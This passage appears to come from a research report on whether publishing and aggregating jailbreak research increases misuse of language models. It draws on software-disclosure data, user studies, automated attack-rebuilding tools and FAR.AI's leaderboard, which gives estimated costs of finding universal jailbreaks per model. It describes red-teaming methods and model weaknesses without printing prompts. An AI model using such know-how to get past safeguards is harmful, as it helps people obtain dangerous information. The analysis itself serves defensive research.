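Later figures show the same trend but cover a different set of flaws. VulnCheck's *Exploitation Timelines* records when a flaw became public and when evidence of its exploitation became public, which may be some time after the first attack. The company's review of the first half of 2025 found that 32.1% of the flaws it covered were exploited on or before the day of publication, up from 23.6% in 2024. Neither series can isolate AI's contribution, since attacks before publication do not depend on anyone turning a published description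 into code. AI should matter most in the days after publication, when, as Bagnall argued, it makes an exploit easier to work out from the patch.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The PHP2Shell case of October 2026 involved a leak, AI-assisted discovery and an emergency patch. Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) counts the two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, among a run of discoveries made with AI. The flaws could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. According to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), they affected every version from 5.4.0, released in 2012.

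The PHP team scheduled its fixes for 14:00 UTC on 21 October, but word of the flaws leaked earlier. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), a software blogger's collection of reports as they appeared, includes a statement from Amazon that its decoy servers had received an exploitation attempt as early as 17 October. OffSeq, a security company with a small network of decoys, saw its first suspicious request at 21:57 UTC on 20 October, about 16 hours before the scheduled release, and a different kind of attempt a little over two hours after it.

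Website operators reacted quickly, and some, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, temporarily limited access to their sites. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes patching worldwide. Some operators tried temporary changes to their settings, but a PHP core developer warned that only an update would protect them. OffSeq lists fixed versions for four release lines and source-code patches for three older ones, but no fix for the even older versions that some servers run.

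Over the first 48 hours, OffSeq's decoys logged attempts from nine internet addresses, one of which sent 269 requests. Nobody could break into these decoys, so the count covers only attempts. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that attacks succeeded against servers a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. By 26 October, however, no one had reported mass exploitation.

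The early attempts show that an embargo can fail before the patch is ready, but they do not show why. Whoever sent the request on 17 October may have seen leaked details or found a flaw independently, perhaps with the same kind of AI tool. Tighter control of information would help against leaks, but only a shorter embargo helps against rediscovery.

The missing wave of attacks is also hard to interpret. In early December Irei was asking whether the security world had overreacted. The reaction may have prevented the damage, since thousands of administrators patched or closed their sites within hours. Reliable exploitation may also have been harder than the headlines implied. And five days is a short time by the standards of the older data. In Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security's records, attackers had exploited 17% of flaws somewhere by the first day of signature deployment, yet that day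 accounted for less than 0.2% of all exploitation activity. Skilled attackers can arrive within hours, while most attacks take months to come. The case is therefore evidence against the idea that a leak gives everyone an exploit overnight, but it cannot show how far the technique will eventually spread.

### Announcing a flaw without describing it

One recent change to disclosure practice treats the news that a flaw exists separately from its technical details. It comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. The team gives vendors 90 days to release a fix and, if they meet the deadline, waits another 30 days before publishing the details. Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security welcomed the extra 30 days when the team introduced them, because companies take so long to install patches.

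In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of also posting a notice about a week after it reports a flaw. The notice names the vendor and product and gives the dates of the report and the deadline, but includes no technical details or exploit. The team mainly wanted to help companies that build another vendor's code into their own products. These companies often learn of a fix late and then take weeks more to pass it on to customers.

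Attackers learn from such a notice that a flaw exists, but not how it works. This helped them little when finding the flaw again took an expert several weeks. It may be more useful to an attacker with a capable AI model and a large computing budget, who can use a reliable hint about where to look. A similar notice about a jailbreak would give attackers less information, since they can already assume that most models have one. It would still let the public track how long the developer takes to fix the problem, and would alert businesses that have built products on the model.

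The second change is that, since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or other remedy. The reports go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the manufacturer must also inform affected users. The Act does not require anyone to publish an exploit or to report flaws that nobody has exploited.

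While the law was still a draft, security specialists objected that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract spies and criminals. The final text lets the national team delay passing on a report in some circumstances. The Act's trigger would also fit jailbreaks poorly. Exploitation of a software flaw is fairly rare and changes how urgently people should respond, but users of a popular chatbot try jailbreaks all the time, so a rule that applied on first use would oblige developers to report almost everything. A workable trigger would need to depend on what the jailbreak unlocked. It is also unclear how far an Act written for hardware and software products applies to a model that people use only through a website.

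### What carries over to jailbreaks

The finding most likely to apply to jailbreaks is that publication makes attacks happen sooner and spread more widely. It appears in data from 2006 and again, for published code, in data from 2017 to 2020. The reason, that attackers no longer have to find the technique themselves, is not specific to software vulnerabilities. Publicity probably also puts pressure on AI vendors, as it does on software vendors.

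The sizes of these effects do not carry over to jailbreaks. Much of the harm from software flaws comes long after a patch exists, on machines that nobody has updated. Organisations took about 900 days to close half of their flaws in Linux and SAP software, but 15 days for Google's products and 28 for Microsoft's. Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security credit automatic updates for part of the difference. Users of hosted models don't have to install fixes, so a 98-day shift in attacks matters little if the technique stops working in a week. The long-run figures are a better guide to open-weight models.

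However, the slow build-up of software attacks may lead people to underestimate how quickly a jailbreak could be used. A software attacker has to find vulnerable machines, get the exploit to work on them and then profit from the access. Someone with a working jailbreak needs only an account with the chatbot. Almost none of the recorded software attacks happen in the first days after publication, but those days could make up most of a jailbreak's useful life.

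Jailbreak filters and software patches also differ in how completely they fix a flaw. Mitra and Ransbotham's more hopeful result, that attacks on published flaws end sooner, depends on countermeasures that make attackers give up. Suppose that 1% of attempts get past a filter like the one Anthropic built after the June 2026 report, and that each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 100 times then has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. In practice, a developer can suspend an account long before its hundredth blocked request, and repeated attempts at one forbidden task are unlikely to be independent. Even so, a persistent attacker has a reason to keep trying against such a filter that they would not have against a patched server.

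Software patches seldom take useful functions away from customers, whereas the same filter also blocked more harmless programming requests. A developer under public pressure can release a fix sooner by blocking a broad class of requests, but this may also block the security researchers who test for flaws. If researchers repeated the work of Arora's group for jailbreaks, they would need to record how many legitimate requests each fix blocks as well as its date. If they recorded only the date, the broadest filter would appear to be the best response.

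They would also need a different source of data. Mitra and Ransbotham observed attacks from the victims' side, through sensors at 960 firms, but a victim of fraud or hacking cannot tell whether the attacker used a jailbroken model to prepare. For hosted models, the evidence is in the developers' logs. For open-weight models running on private computers, there may be no logs.

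## What feeds, podcasts and summaries do to a paper's reach

Outsiders cannot see AI developers' logs, so researchers studying aggregation have mostly counted social media posts, votes, views and citations. These counts give a rough idea of how many people might have heard of a paper, but they are much weaker evidence of whether anyone learned to use its technique.

### How papers reach readers in 2026

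AI researchers post most of their preprints on arXiv, a server that receives nearly 30,000 papers a month. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, publishes a list called Daily Papers, where users vote for preprints they find notable. About 2–3% of arXiv papers make the list, an average of 18.8 on weekdays and 3.3 on weekends, according to *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang et al., 2026). The service described in that paper takes these user-selected papers and has Google's Gemini model write a summary of two to four sentences, an account of strengths and weaknesses, and keywords for each, in English and Chinese.

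Other services also automate the choice of papers. One issue of a daily digest, *June 11, 2026 Research Brief* (2026), picked 30 of 315 papers that arXiv had announced one to two days earlier, and gave each a score, tags and a one-line reason for its selection. *MapHub* (2026) describes a tool that scores every new astronomy paper separately for each member of a research group. In a blind test, the tool's top-scoring 10% of papers included about 70% of the papers that raters put in their own top 5%. Simple text matching found about a third. The tool runs on a standard Claude subscription and is meant to work in any field. Anyone who wants a feed of jailbreak papers can therefore probably build one, which limits what large aggregators could achieve by agreeing to skip those papers.

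Social media accounts can be faster than digests. *TweetPap* (2021) found that nine of the ten accounts posting the most arXiv papers on Twitter, now X, were bots. *Position* (Weissburg, Arora and colleagues, 2024) studied two curators with large audiences, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki. Half of the papers they shared had been on arXiv for less than 24 hours, and 95% for less than a week.

Generated audio usually starts with a reader who already has the paper. *AI-generated podcasts* (2025) dates the format to September 2024, when Google's NotebookLM began turning uploaded documents into spoken conversations. An episode made for private use helps its maker understand the paper, but other people learn of the paper through audio only if someone publishes the episode.

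Databases of attack papers are slower. Promptfoo's *LLM Security Database* has 985 entries summarising security research, though some concern defences or privacy. New papers wait in a queue until a person approves them, and the site promises no daily schedule. According to Promptfoo's *Research Data API*, anyone can search the entries by model, category or date without logging in, and nobody has independently verified any of the findings. In the Bass equation, p is the rate at which people pick up a technique from outside sources. A post on X causes a spike in p because it gets most of its attention in a short burst, while a database entry causes a small, lasting increase because it remains easy to find.

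Most of these channels lead to code indirectly. Promptfoo's entries link to the source paper, and Du and colleagues' published data have no field for code. Hugging Face's paper pages have slots for related models, datasets and demonstrations, although the page for FLARE-AI, by Longpre and colleagues, lists none. That page also offers a command that fetches the paper for an AI agent. *TweetPap* found that the code-hosting site GitHub was among the ten domains linked most often in Twitter posts about papers. If a paper mentions its released code, a reader can get from a feed's link to the code in a click or two.

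### Measured effects on reach

Weissburg and colleagues provide the most careful estimate of how a post by an influential account affects a paper's citations. They paired each paper that AK or Komatsuzaki had shared with a similar paper, matching on nine variables, including year, publication venue, open access, topic, number of authors, and the prominence of both the first author and the best-known author. The 6,890 papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, against 14 for their matches. For Komatsuzaki's 955 papers, the medians were 31 and 12.

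Curators may simply pick better papers. To check, Weissburg and colleagues compared peer reviewers' scores for the 939 pairs that had them, and found no significant difference. They then used the scores to correct for hidden differences in quality, on the assumption that a post affects citations but not reviews. Their estimate is

effect = (C₁ − R₁) − (C₀ − R₀)

where C is the share of papers with many citations and R the share with high review scores, for shared papers (1) and unshared papers (0). Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of shared papers and 41% of unshared ones are highly cited, while 52% and 50% have high scores. The raw difference of 19 percentage points then shrinks to 17. In the real data, sharing raised a paper's chance of reaching the top half for citations by 19 points before the correction. The corrected effects were smaller but still statistically significant.

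The correction cannot remove every difference that reviewers overlook. Public code probably remains as a difference, because it was not among the nine matching variables. *Position* (2026), a separate paper on reproducibility in machine learning, found that papers with public code at five major AI conferences averaged more than twice as many citations as papers without it. If curators prefer papers with code, some of the apparent effect of a post is due to the code, or to whatever leads authors to release it.

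Weissburg and colleagues also cite randomised trials, published in 2016 and 2023, that found no significant effect of tweets on citations. Randomised trials are stronger evidence than matched comparisons, but these trials tested other kinds of promotion. The two AI curators had far more followers than the accounts in earlier research, and AI researchers use X more than most. It is therefore plausible that the curators' tweets modestly increase citations, though the twofold gap in median citations probably overstates the effect.

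Attention on ranked lists is also uneven. Du and colleagues report that the median paper on Daily Papers gets 13 votes, while one in ten gets more than 52 and the highest total is 664. Papers that combine topics in unusual ways get about twice the median votes of conventional ones. If the same holds for attack papers, a new kind of jailbreak will reach more people than a variation on an old one. Developers are also less likely to have a defence ready for the new kind.

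### Why citations and views are poor measures of use by attackers

The people who cite a jailbreak paper are writing other papers, many of them on defences, and attackers who use the technique don't cite it. Citations also arrive too late to show which new papers deserve reading, which is why *KnowMe Paper Radar* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking tool built around authors' reputations instead. Citations would be even less timely for a jailbreak that a developer fixes within weeks.

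Views accumulate faster and measure awareness more closely, but a view may come from a bot, a defender or someone scrolling past. Who sees a paper therefore matters as much as how many people see it. Roughly, p is the rate at which possible users see a paper multiplied by the chance that someone who sees it goes on to get the technique. Suppose a feed triples the number of viewers, but the new viewers are only a tenth as likely as the original ones to get the technique. Then p grows by 20% (1 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2), while views grow by 200%.

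View counts on posts can also miss readers, because an AI agent that reads a paper for its user doesn't add to them. *DeepXiv-SDK* (2026) describes a service that gives agents access to 2.9 million arXiv papers, with machine-written summaries of each section for 2.7 million of them.

### What summaries lose and exaggerate

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 machine summaries with the scientific and medical texts they summarised. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion: dropping a quantity to make a claim about a whole category, moving a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. Three of the ten models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Summaries by Claude models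 did not differ significantly from the original texts in how broadly they generalised. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared machine summaries of 100 medical articles with expert summaries from a medical digest. The odds of containing a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for the machine summaries. An odds ratio exaggerates the difference in rates when an outcome is common. If 30% of the expert summaries contained a broad generalisation, about 68% of the machine summaries would, a little over twice as many. The experts were writing for other experts, so they may have been more careful than journalists or press officers.

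Those models are now old, but newer ones still overstate results. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked six current systems whether anyone had already studied 40 research questions taken from newly accepted papers. In 43 cases a system claimed that an earlier paper had fully or almost fully answered the question, and independent checks found 34 of those claims wrong. When Zyskind asked the same systems to check the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34. Judging whether a question is new is a different task from summarising a paper, so the error rate may not be the same for summaries. Still, the result suggests that an aggregator could catch many exaggerations by having the model check its summary against the full text.

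Podcasts add material from outside the paper. *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy, 2026) generated episodes from about 1,500 documents and used GPT-4o to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the source supported each speaker's turn. GPT-4o's own scripts had the highest average, 3.89, which may be inflated because the same model wrote and rated them. A low rating does not necessarily mean a statement is false. In one example, an episode about a 2017 paper mentioned ChatGPT, which is part of the paper's legacy but is not mentioned in it.

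*Not too long do read* (2025) found that one-line machine-generated summaries of papers varied greatly in length and could be harder to read than the abstract, so newcomers do not always gain much from them.

For an attack paper, the change of tense may be the most important of these errors. A summary that changes "the technique bypassed the filters" to "the technique bypasses the filters" no longer leaves room for a later fix. Low-skill users who believe it may waste time on a jailbreak that has stopped working. The exaggeration may also attract people who would have ignored an accurate summary, and some of them will try the technique while it still works.

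Lost detail has the opposite effect, because it makes a reader less likely to be able to use the technique. None of these studies measured how much of a method survives in a summary. Peters and Chin-Yee found that summaries left out qualifiers about how far a result applies, but a summary can drop those and still keep the central idea. Du and colleagues give Gemini the full paper where they can, so that it captures details of the method beyond the abstract. Readers can also follow the link or ask a chatbot about the rest. Lost detail therefore protects mainly against people who read only the summary. If an exaggerated summary doubles the audience but halves each reader's chance of getting the technique, the two effects cancel and p stays the same.

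### One paper's route through the channels

FAR.AI's leaderboard is a harmless example to follow because it ranks models' safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) made it public on 29 July 2026. FAR.AI released the technical report at the same time and said it had withheld some attacks.

Three days later, Antipov (2026) covered the leaderboard for a Russian security news site in *Инструкция по созданию ядерной бомбы за 58 долларов* ("Instructions for building a nuclear bomb for 58 dollars"). The page shows 5,021 views. The $58 was the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and FAR.AI had explained in its announcement that its figures are not market prices. Researchers have measured this kind of overstatement in machine summaries, but this example carried a journalist's byline.

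The preprint by Timm and colleagues followed in August. FAR.AI's co-founder Adam Gleave discussed the results in an interview on *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the human-hosted podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The report had reached other researchers by 14 September, 47 days after the launch. That is the access date given in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), a paper about compliance with the EU's AI Act.

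Press coverage began before the preprint was posted and the feeds that monitor arXiv could pick it up, so a disclosure rule that applied only from the preprint date would have come too late. The announcement, news story, podcast and preprint also overlapped, so if attempts to jailbreak the weaker models had risen that August, nobody could have said which one was responsible.

### Data that would test a link to misuse

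No published study appears to establish or rule out a link between the aggregation of jailbreak papers and misuse. The service in *DeepXiv-SDK* already collects some of the data such a study would need. It searches X every day for links to arXiv and has recorded views, likes and reposts for 448,825 papers. The rest would have to come from AI developers, who could record how many accounts tried each published technique each day, how often it worked and what the users asked for. Developers would need to record the requests because researchers and the developers' own testers also try new techniques, so more attempts do not necessarily mean more misuse.

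Ranked lists offer a way around the problem that feeds choose papers already likely to attract attention. When a digest takes the top 30 of 315 papers, those ranked 30th and 31st are probably about equally interesting, but only one gets the publicity. Researchers could compare techniques from papers just above and just below such cut-offs, provided the digests kept the scores of papers they rejected. They would need a large sample. Suppose 10% of techniques below the line turn up in harmful requests within two weeks, and 20% of those above it. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of papers needed on each side is about

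n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196

Promptfoo's whole catalogue has 985 entries, and few of those papers would fall near a cut-off, so the researchers would have to combine many digests over a long period.

Randomly delaying coverage would be a cleaner test. An aggregator could hold back each jailbreak paper for zero to seven days, chosen at random, while developers recorded whether harmful attempts began when the preprint appeared or when the feed covered it. The trial would include only papers the feed would have covered anyway. However, other feeds would carry the same papers in the meantime, so the trial would measure only what one feed adds to the rest. That could be close to zero even if feeds have a large effect together.

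## Experiments with novices and with automated tools

A trial that isolated a feed's effect on how many people see a jailbreak technique would still not show whether those people could use it. That depends on how much skill the technique takes and how far software can replace that skill.

### A user study from 2024

The most direct test of novices is now dated. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth and asked them to rate their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The 46 who rated themselves 5 or lower counted as novices and the other 46 as experts. Nearly two-thirds of the participants were aged 18 to 25, and all had used ChatGPT before. Half of the novices and half of the experts could use ChatGPT as an assistant, which made four groups of 23.

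The researchers asked every participant to get OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. They explained what a jailbreak was but showed no examples. Participants could try as often as they liked and stop whenever they wanted, and they received a $15 gift card. The researchers then scored the model's answers by hand.

Novices often succeeded in jailbreaking the model, though experts reached the top scores more often and some novices failed on every attempt. Most novices (39 of 46) and 11 of the 46 experts began by asking directly for the fake story, and the model refused every time. Twenty-one novices tried small changes to the request, which also failed. But novices also came up with strategies like those already circulating online, and their versions were more varied than the experts'. One approach novices devised worked at least once for everyone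 who tried it.

If novices can succeed without reading any papers, papers add less to what they can do. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, these participants would have had the knowledge anyway. However, 41 of the experts imitated existing jailbreaks, often reusing the same keywords, so part of their expertise was familiarity with public techniques. Their better scores suggest that this familiarity helps, even on a weakly defended model. How much it helps is unclear from the study, because people who rate themselves highly may also have more practice or patience. One of the study's two measures added up the scores from all of a person's attempts, which favors people who make more of them.

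Yu and colleagues found no statistically significant gain from using ChatGPT as an assistant. With 46 people in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.58 standard deviations (2.8 × √(2/46)) and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. A moderate benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. The study also used a 2024 version of ChatGPT.

Simply repeating a harmful request can be enough to get a harmful answer from a weak model. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, with identical wording, to Llama 2, a small open-weight model from 2023. For half of the requests, a fairly strict automated judge rated at least one answer as harmful.

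### Novices and better-guarded models

Evidence about novices using newer models is less direct. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave difficult biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Of the participants with model access, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards.

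The figure does not fully support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the safeguards hardly impeded novices. It comes from an analysis of what participants wrote while solving the problems, and those who didn't mention a safeguard may never have encountered one. The models refused some requests in a long virology task, so safeguards were active in at least part of the study. Some participants also had experience testing language models or writing prompts, so they were novices in biology but perhaps not in jailbreaking.

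According to Timm and colleagues, Anthropic introduced its dedicated filters against universal jailbreaks with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. This was halfway through the biology study's data collection, and only 11% of participants used that model. The 89.6% figure therefore mostly reflects models without the kind of filter that a novice would face on the best-defended services today.

The biology study also found that the models often scored higher alone than novices who used them. A low-skill user who gets past a safeguard may likewise fail to get the model's best answer. That gap gives some protection for now, but it could shrink as people get better at using models or leave more of the work to them.

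### Software in place of skill

As early as 2024, Yu and colleagues built an automated system that revised 766 failed jailbreak prompts and got 729 of them to work, a much clearer result than the one for people with an AI assistant. Two projects from 2026 are more relevant to published research because they started from other people's attacks.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turned published papers into working test modules in an average of 28.2 minutes, without human help. The 30 rebuilt attacks succeeded about as often as the papers had reported, with an average difference of 0.26 percentage points. Differences in opposite directions offset each other in that average, and individual attacks came out up to 16 points lower or 20 points higher. Fang and colleagues say that engineers who add new attacks to testing suites by hand take weeks or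 months after publication.

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their system could make misuse easier as well as help defenders test their models. It is an example of AI tools moving the Goldilocks zone downwards. However, they built it for a fixed set of benchmarks and had the expertise to see when a rebuilt attack was wrong. A low-skill user would need somebody else to supply and maintain such a system.

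*Claudini* (2026) asked AI agents to improve existing attacks rather than just rebuild them. Against one open-weight safety filter, their best attack succeeded on 80% of test requests, compared with under 50% for the best earlier method. The agents mostly recombined and tuned known ideas, and the authors saw no fundamentally new method.

The agents depended heavily on access to earlier work. With a library of 33 earlier methods, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 reached an error score of 0.12 (lower is better). When it started with only one earlier method and an internet connection, it reached 2.12. For GPT-5.5, the scores were 1.06 and 6.03.

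This complicates the lesson of the 2024 user study. Novices didn't need the literature when the target was weak, but capable agents did much worse without it. Published attacks may therefore matter increasingly as material for software, including software used by people who would never read the papers. However, the library held working code and past results, so the comparison shows the value of organised code more than of papers. It also covers just two agents, and the error score is only a proxy for successful attacks. These attack methods need full access to a model's internals, so they can't be run directly against a hosted model. For that reason, *Claudini* describes the potential for high-risk misuse as limited.

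### Public techniques against current safeguards

Timm and colleagues ran the tests on FAR.AI's leaderboard in June and July 2026. The results show how well mostly public techniques work against well-funded defences. One experienced tester assembled all 500 expert-chosen combinations. The requests covered five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Each combination was first tested on eight requests per field. Those that succeeded on at least half were tested on 24 more, and those that passed the second round were tested on the full set of 72. The 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak applied to this full set.

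The table gives the results of the random search. The average cost is the total spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The last column gives the estimated cost for an attacker to find one jailbreak and confirm that it works reliably.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 tries | Average cost of each | Cost of finding and confirming one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | $102–206, depending on the field; over $14,200 in biology |
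| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | $307–581, depending on the field; over $14,200 in biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 in every field |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 in every field |

The ranking of the models is much more stable than the dollar figures. FAR.AI's announcement lists the average cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in cyber as $24, which makes cyber the model's weakest field by that measure. Under the second estimate, the cost in cyber is $206, the highest of the four fields in which the search broke Grok 4.5. When Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions behind the second estimate, the amounts changed several-fold but the models stayed in the same order.

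Biology is an important exception to the low prices, because the random search found no universal jailbreak in that field for any of the four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* nevertheless states that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that drew harmful information in every field tested. Both findings can be true, since an attack can produce some harmful answers in biology without reaching the 75% threshold, but someone who reads only the announcement would probably miss the difference.

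Many combinations could still work even though none of the 1,000 tried did. If a share p of all combinations worked, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row would be (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The toolkit can produce more than 100 million combinations, so if the sample was representative, as many as 300,000 could work on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, though the actual number may be zero. The test also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which Timm and colleagues say can be particularly effective against the best-defended models.

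For the weaker models, by contrast, the counts are probably too low. Timm and colleagues used three automated checks to flag harmful answers and compared the results with 600 human labels. The checks wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers and missed 23.6% of harmful ones. If those errors were spread evenly across answers, a combination that truly succeeded on 90% of requests would score only about 69% and fail the test. The errors probably cluster on borderline answers, so the strongest jailbreaks' scores would drop less, but some universal jailbreaks must have been missed.

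The prices also exclude the work of building the toolkit, which took most of the skill. If an expert earned $100 an hour, $58 would pay for 35 minutes of work. FAR.AI says in its announcement that someone could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks with a simple web search in about 15 minutes, but a novice would still have to assemble them.

### What laboratory scores measure

All these experiments depend on how researchers judge whether an answer counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models and scored the results in three ways. For attacks that relied on translation, a simple check for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a stricter method that also scored how specific and convincing each answer was gave 2.7%. Many of the supposed successes were harmless. On one model, 31 of the 50 final answers merely translated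 the request instead of answering it.

The refusal check gave an average of 68.3% across all eight attacks, and the stricter judge gave 26.8%. Nguyen and colleagues caution that disagreement between judges does not show which one is right, and they did not validate the stricter judge against human labels.

A rate reported in one paper therefore can't be compared with a rate from another unless both used the same judge. Comparisons within a study are more reliable. Fang and colleagues used one automated judge for all models when they compared targets, and Timm and colleagues used the same three checks throughout, so scoring errors should affect their rankings of models less than their absolute rates.

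A judge that could perfectly identify whether a model complied would still not measure harm. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific, relevant and usable in form, but not whether they were correct or would have helped anyone carry out an attack. Some earlier research found that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable. The poor quality of jailbroken answers is therefore a weak reason for reassurance.

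### Whether the target matters more than the paper

Together, the experiments suggest that the difficulty of a jailbreak depends more on the target model than on access to papers. The best evidence comes from running the same attacks on different models. When Fang and colleagues ran their 30 rebuilt attacks on ten models, the average success rate was 78.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 29.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.1% for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. In Timm and colleagues' tests, the expert-chosen combinations that worked well on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced no universal jailbreak for the two strongest models.

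Companies that sell security products report similar differences. Among the 15 models Cisco tested, success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for attacks in a single message and from 7.89% to 88.30% for attacks spread over a conversation. For one model, Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of attacks over a conversation was 45 percentage points lower with its reasoning mode on. In its August update, F5 (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 highest for security and Grok 4.5 lowest, in line with FAR.AI's results.

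Almost none of these studies varied access to papers, which weakens this inference. The effect of the target model looks larger than the effect of access partly because it is the only one they measured. *Claudini* did vary access to earlier work and found a large effect, but it tested AI agents with a collection of code. To compare the two effects in people, researchers would have to give the literature to some novices and nothing to others, then have both groups try to jailbreak weak and strong models.

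Access to a particular paper may also help an attacker more when the target model has a stronger defence on average. Each of the 30 attacks succeeded at least half the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so an attacker gained little from knowing which to choose. On GPT-OSS-120B, half of the attacks never worked, but two succeeded more than half the time. An attacker choosing at random would have had a 1 in 15 chance of picking one of those two, while someone who had read the right paper could have started with it.

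Attackers can also switch to a different model. A new paper about Claude Fable 5 adds little for someone who wants help with a cyberattack and has a toolkit like FAR.AI's, while Grok 4.5 is still easy to break and capable enough for the job. This doesn't apply in biology, where the random search found no weakly defended model to switch to. It could also stop applying elsewhere as weaker models' defenses improve. Expert selection found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5.

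### Whether withholding code still protects

*Jailbreak Foundry* also offers a test of the second inference, that withholding code protects less when software can rebuild it. Eight of its 30 attacks had no usable public code, so the system worked from the papers' text alone. Its versions succeeded about 86% of the time on average, compared with about 90% in the original papers. For those eight attacks, the lack of code gave almost no protection from anyone with such a system.

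A second comparison gives the inference less support. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the text alone and once from the text and the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% with the text alone and 86.3% with the code. The code added about 5 percentage points for the simplest methods and nearly 49 for the most complicated one. The researchers chose these five partly because the rebuilt versions had done unusually well with code available, which probably exaggerates the average benefit. The eight attacks without code may also have been easier to describe fully in words.

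Both comparisons mostly targeted GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Small mistakes in rebuilding an attack might matter more against a better-defended model, in which case having the code would help an attacker more. The advantage that *Claudini*'s agents got from a library of working code supports this possibility.

Withholding code therefore still makes an attack less reliable, especially if the method is complicated, but it no longer delays someone with the right software for long. For low-skill users, the release of a general tool for rebuilding attacks could matter more than the release of code for any single paper. Leaving key details out of the text as well should protect better, since the complicated attacks became much less effective when the system had to guess at details that were left out unintentionally. FAR.AI removed operational details from the public version of its own report, sent the full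 version to the developers before publication, and offers it on request to governments and established security researchers.

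## What is seen among jailbreak communities and criminals

Laboratory tests can't show where people who misuse AI models get their jailbreaks, so researchers have collected prompts from public sites, read criminal forums, interviewed former fighters and recovered criminals' own chat logs. They have found a great deal of sharing between users and almost no sign of anyone starting from a research paper.

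### Prompts shared online in 2023

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the founding study of this kind, covers 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on 14 sources: three Reddit communities, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three websites and two existing datasets. Of these prompts, 1,405 (about 9%) were classed as jailbreaks, mostly based on the labels users had given them.

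Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. But 28 kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average. If no two of them shared the same jailbreak, these 3.5% of accounts supplied about 18% of the jailbreaks. The most active account posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

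Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks until August 2023, but from September websites that collect prompts supplied more than 75%. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), users of one such site, JailbreakChat, uploaded jailbreaks, the site vetted them briefly, and logged-in visitors voted on whether they worked. A newcomer could take the top entry without understanding it. However, the site ranked jailbreaks by their running total of votes, so one that had stopped working could stay near the top until enough people changed their votes.

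Shen and colleagues also grouped the jailbreaks into 131 families with similar wording. Nine in ten families had fewer than nine members, and on average these small families reached two sources and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger families reached seven sources and lasted 208 days. The jailbreaks usually reached websites last, an average of 23 days after Reddit or Discord. After appearing on Discord, one family took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit, apparently because users asked one another not to post it publicly, where developers might notice it and fix the flaw.

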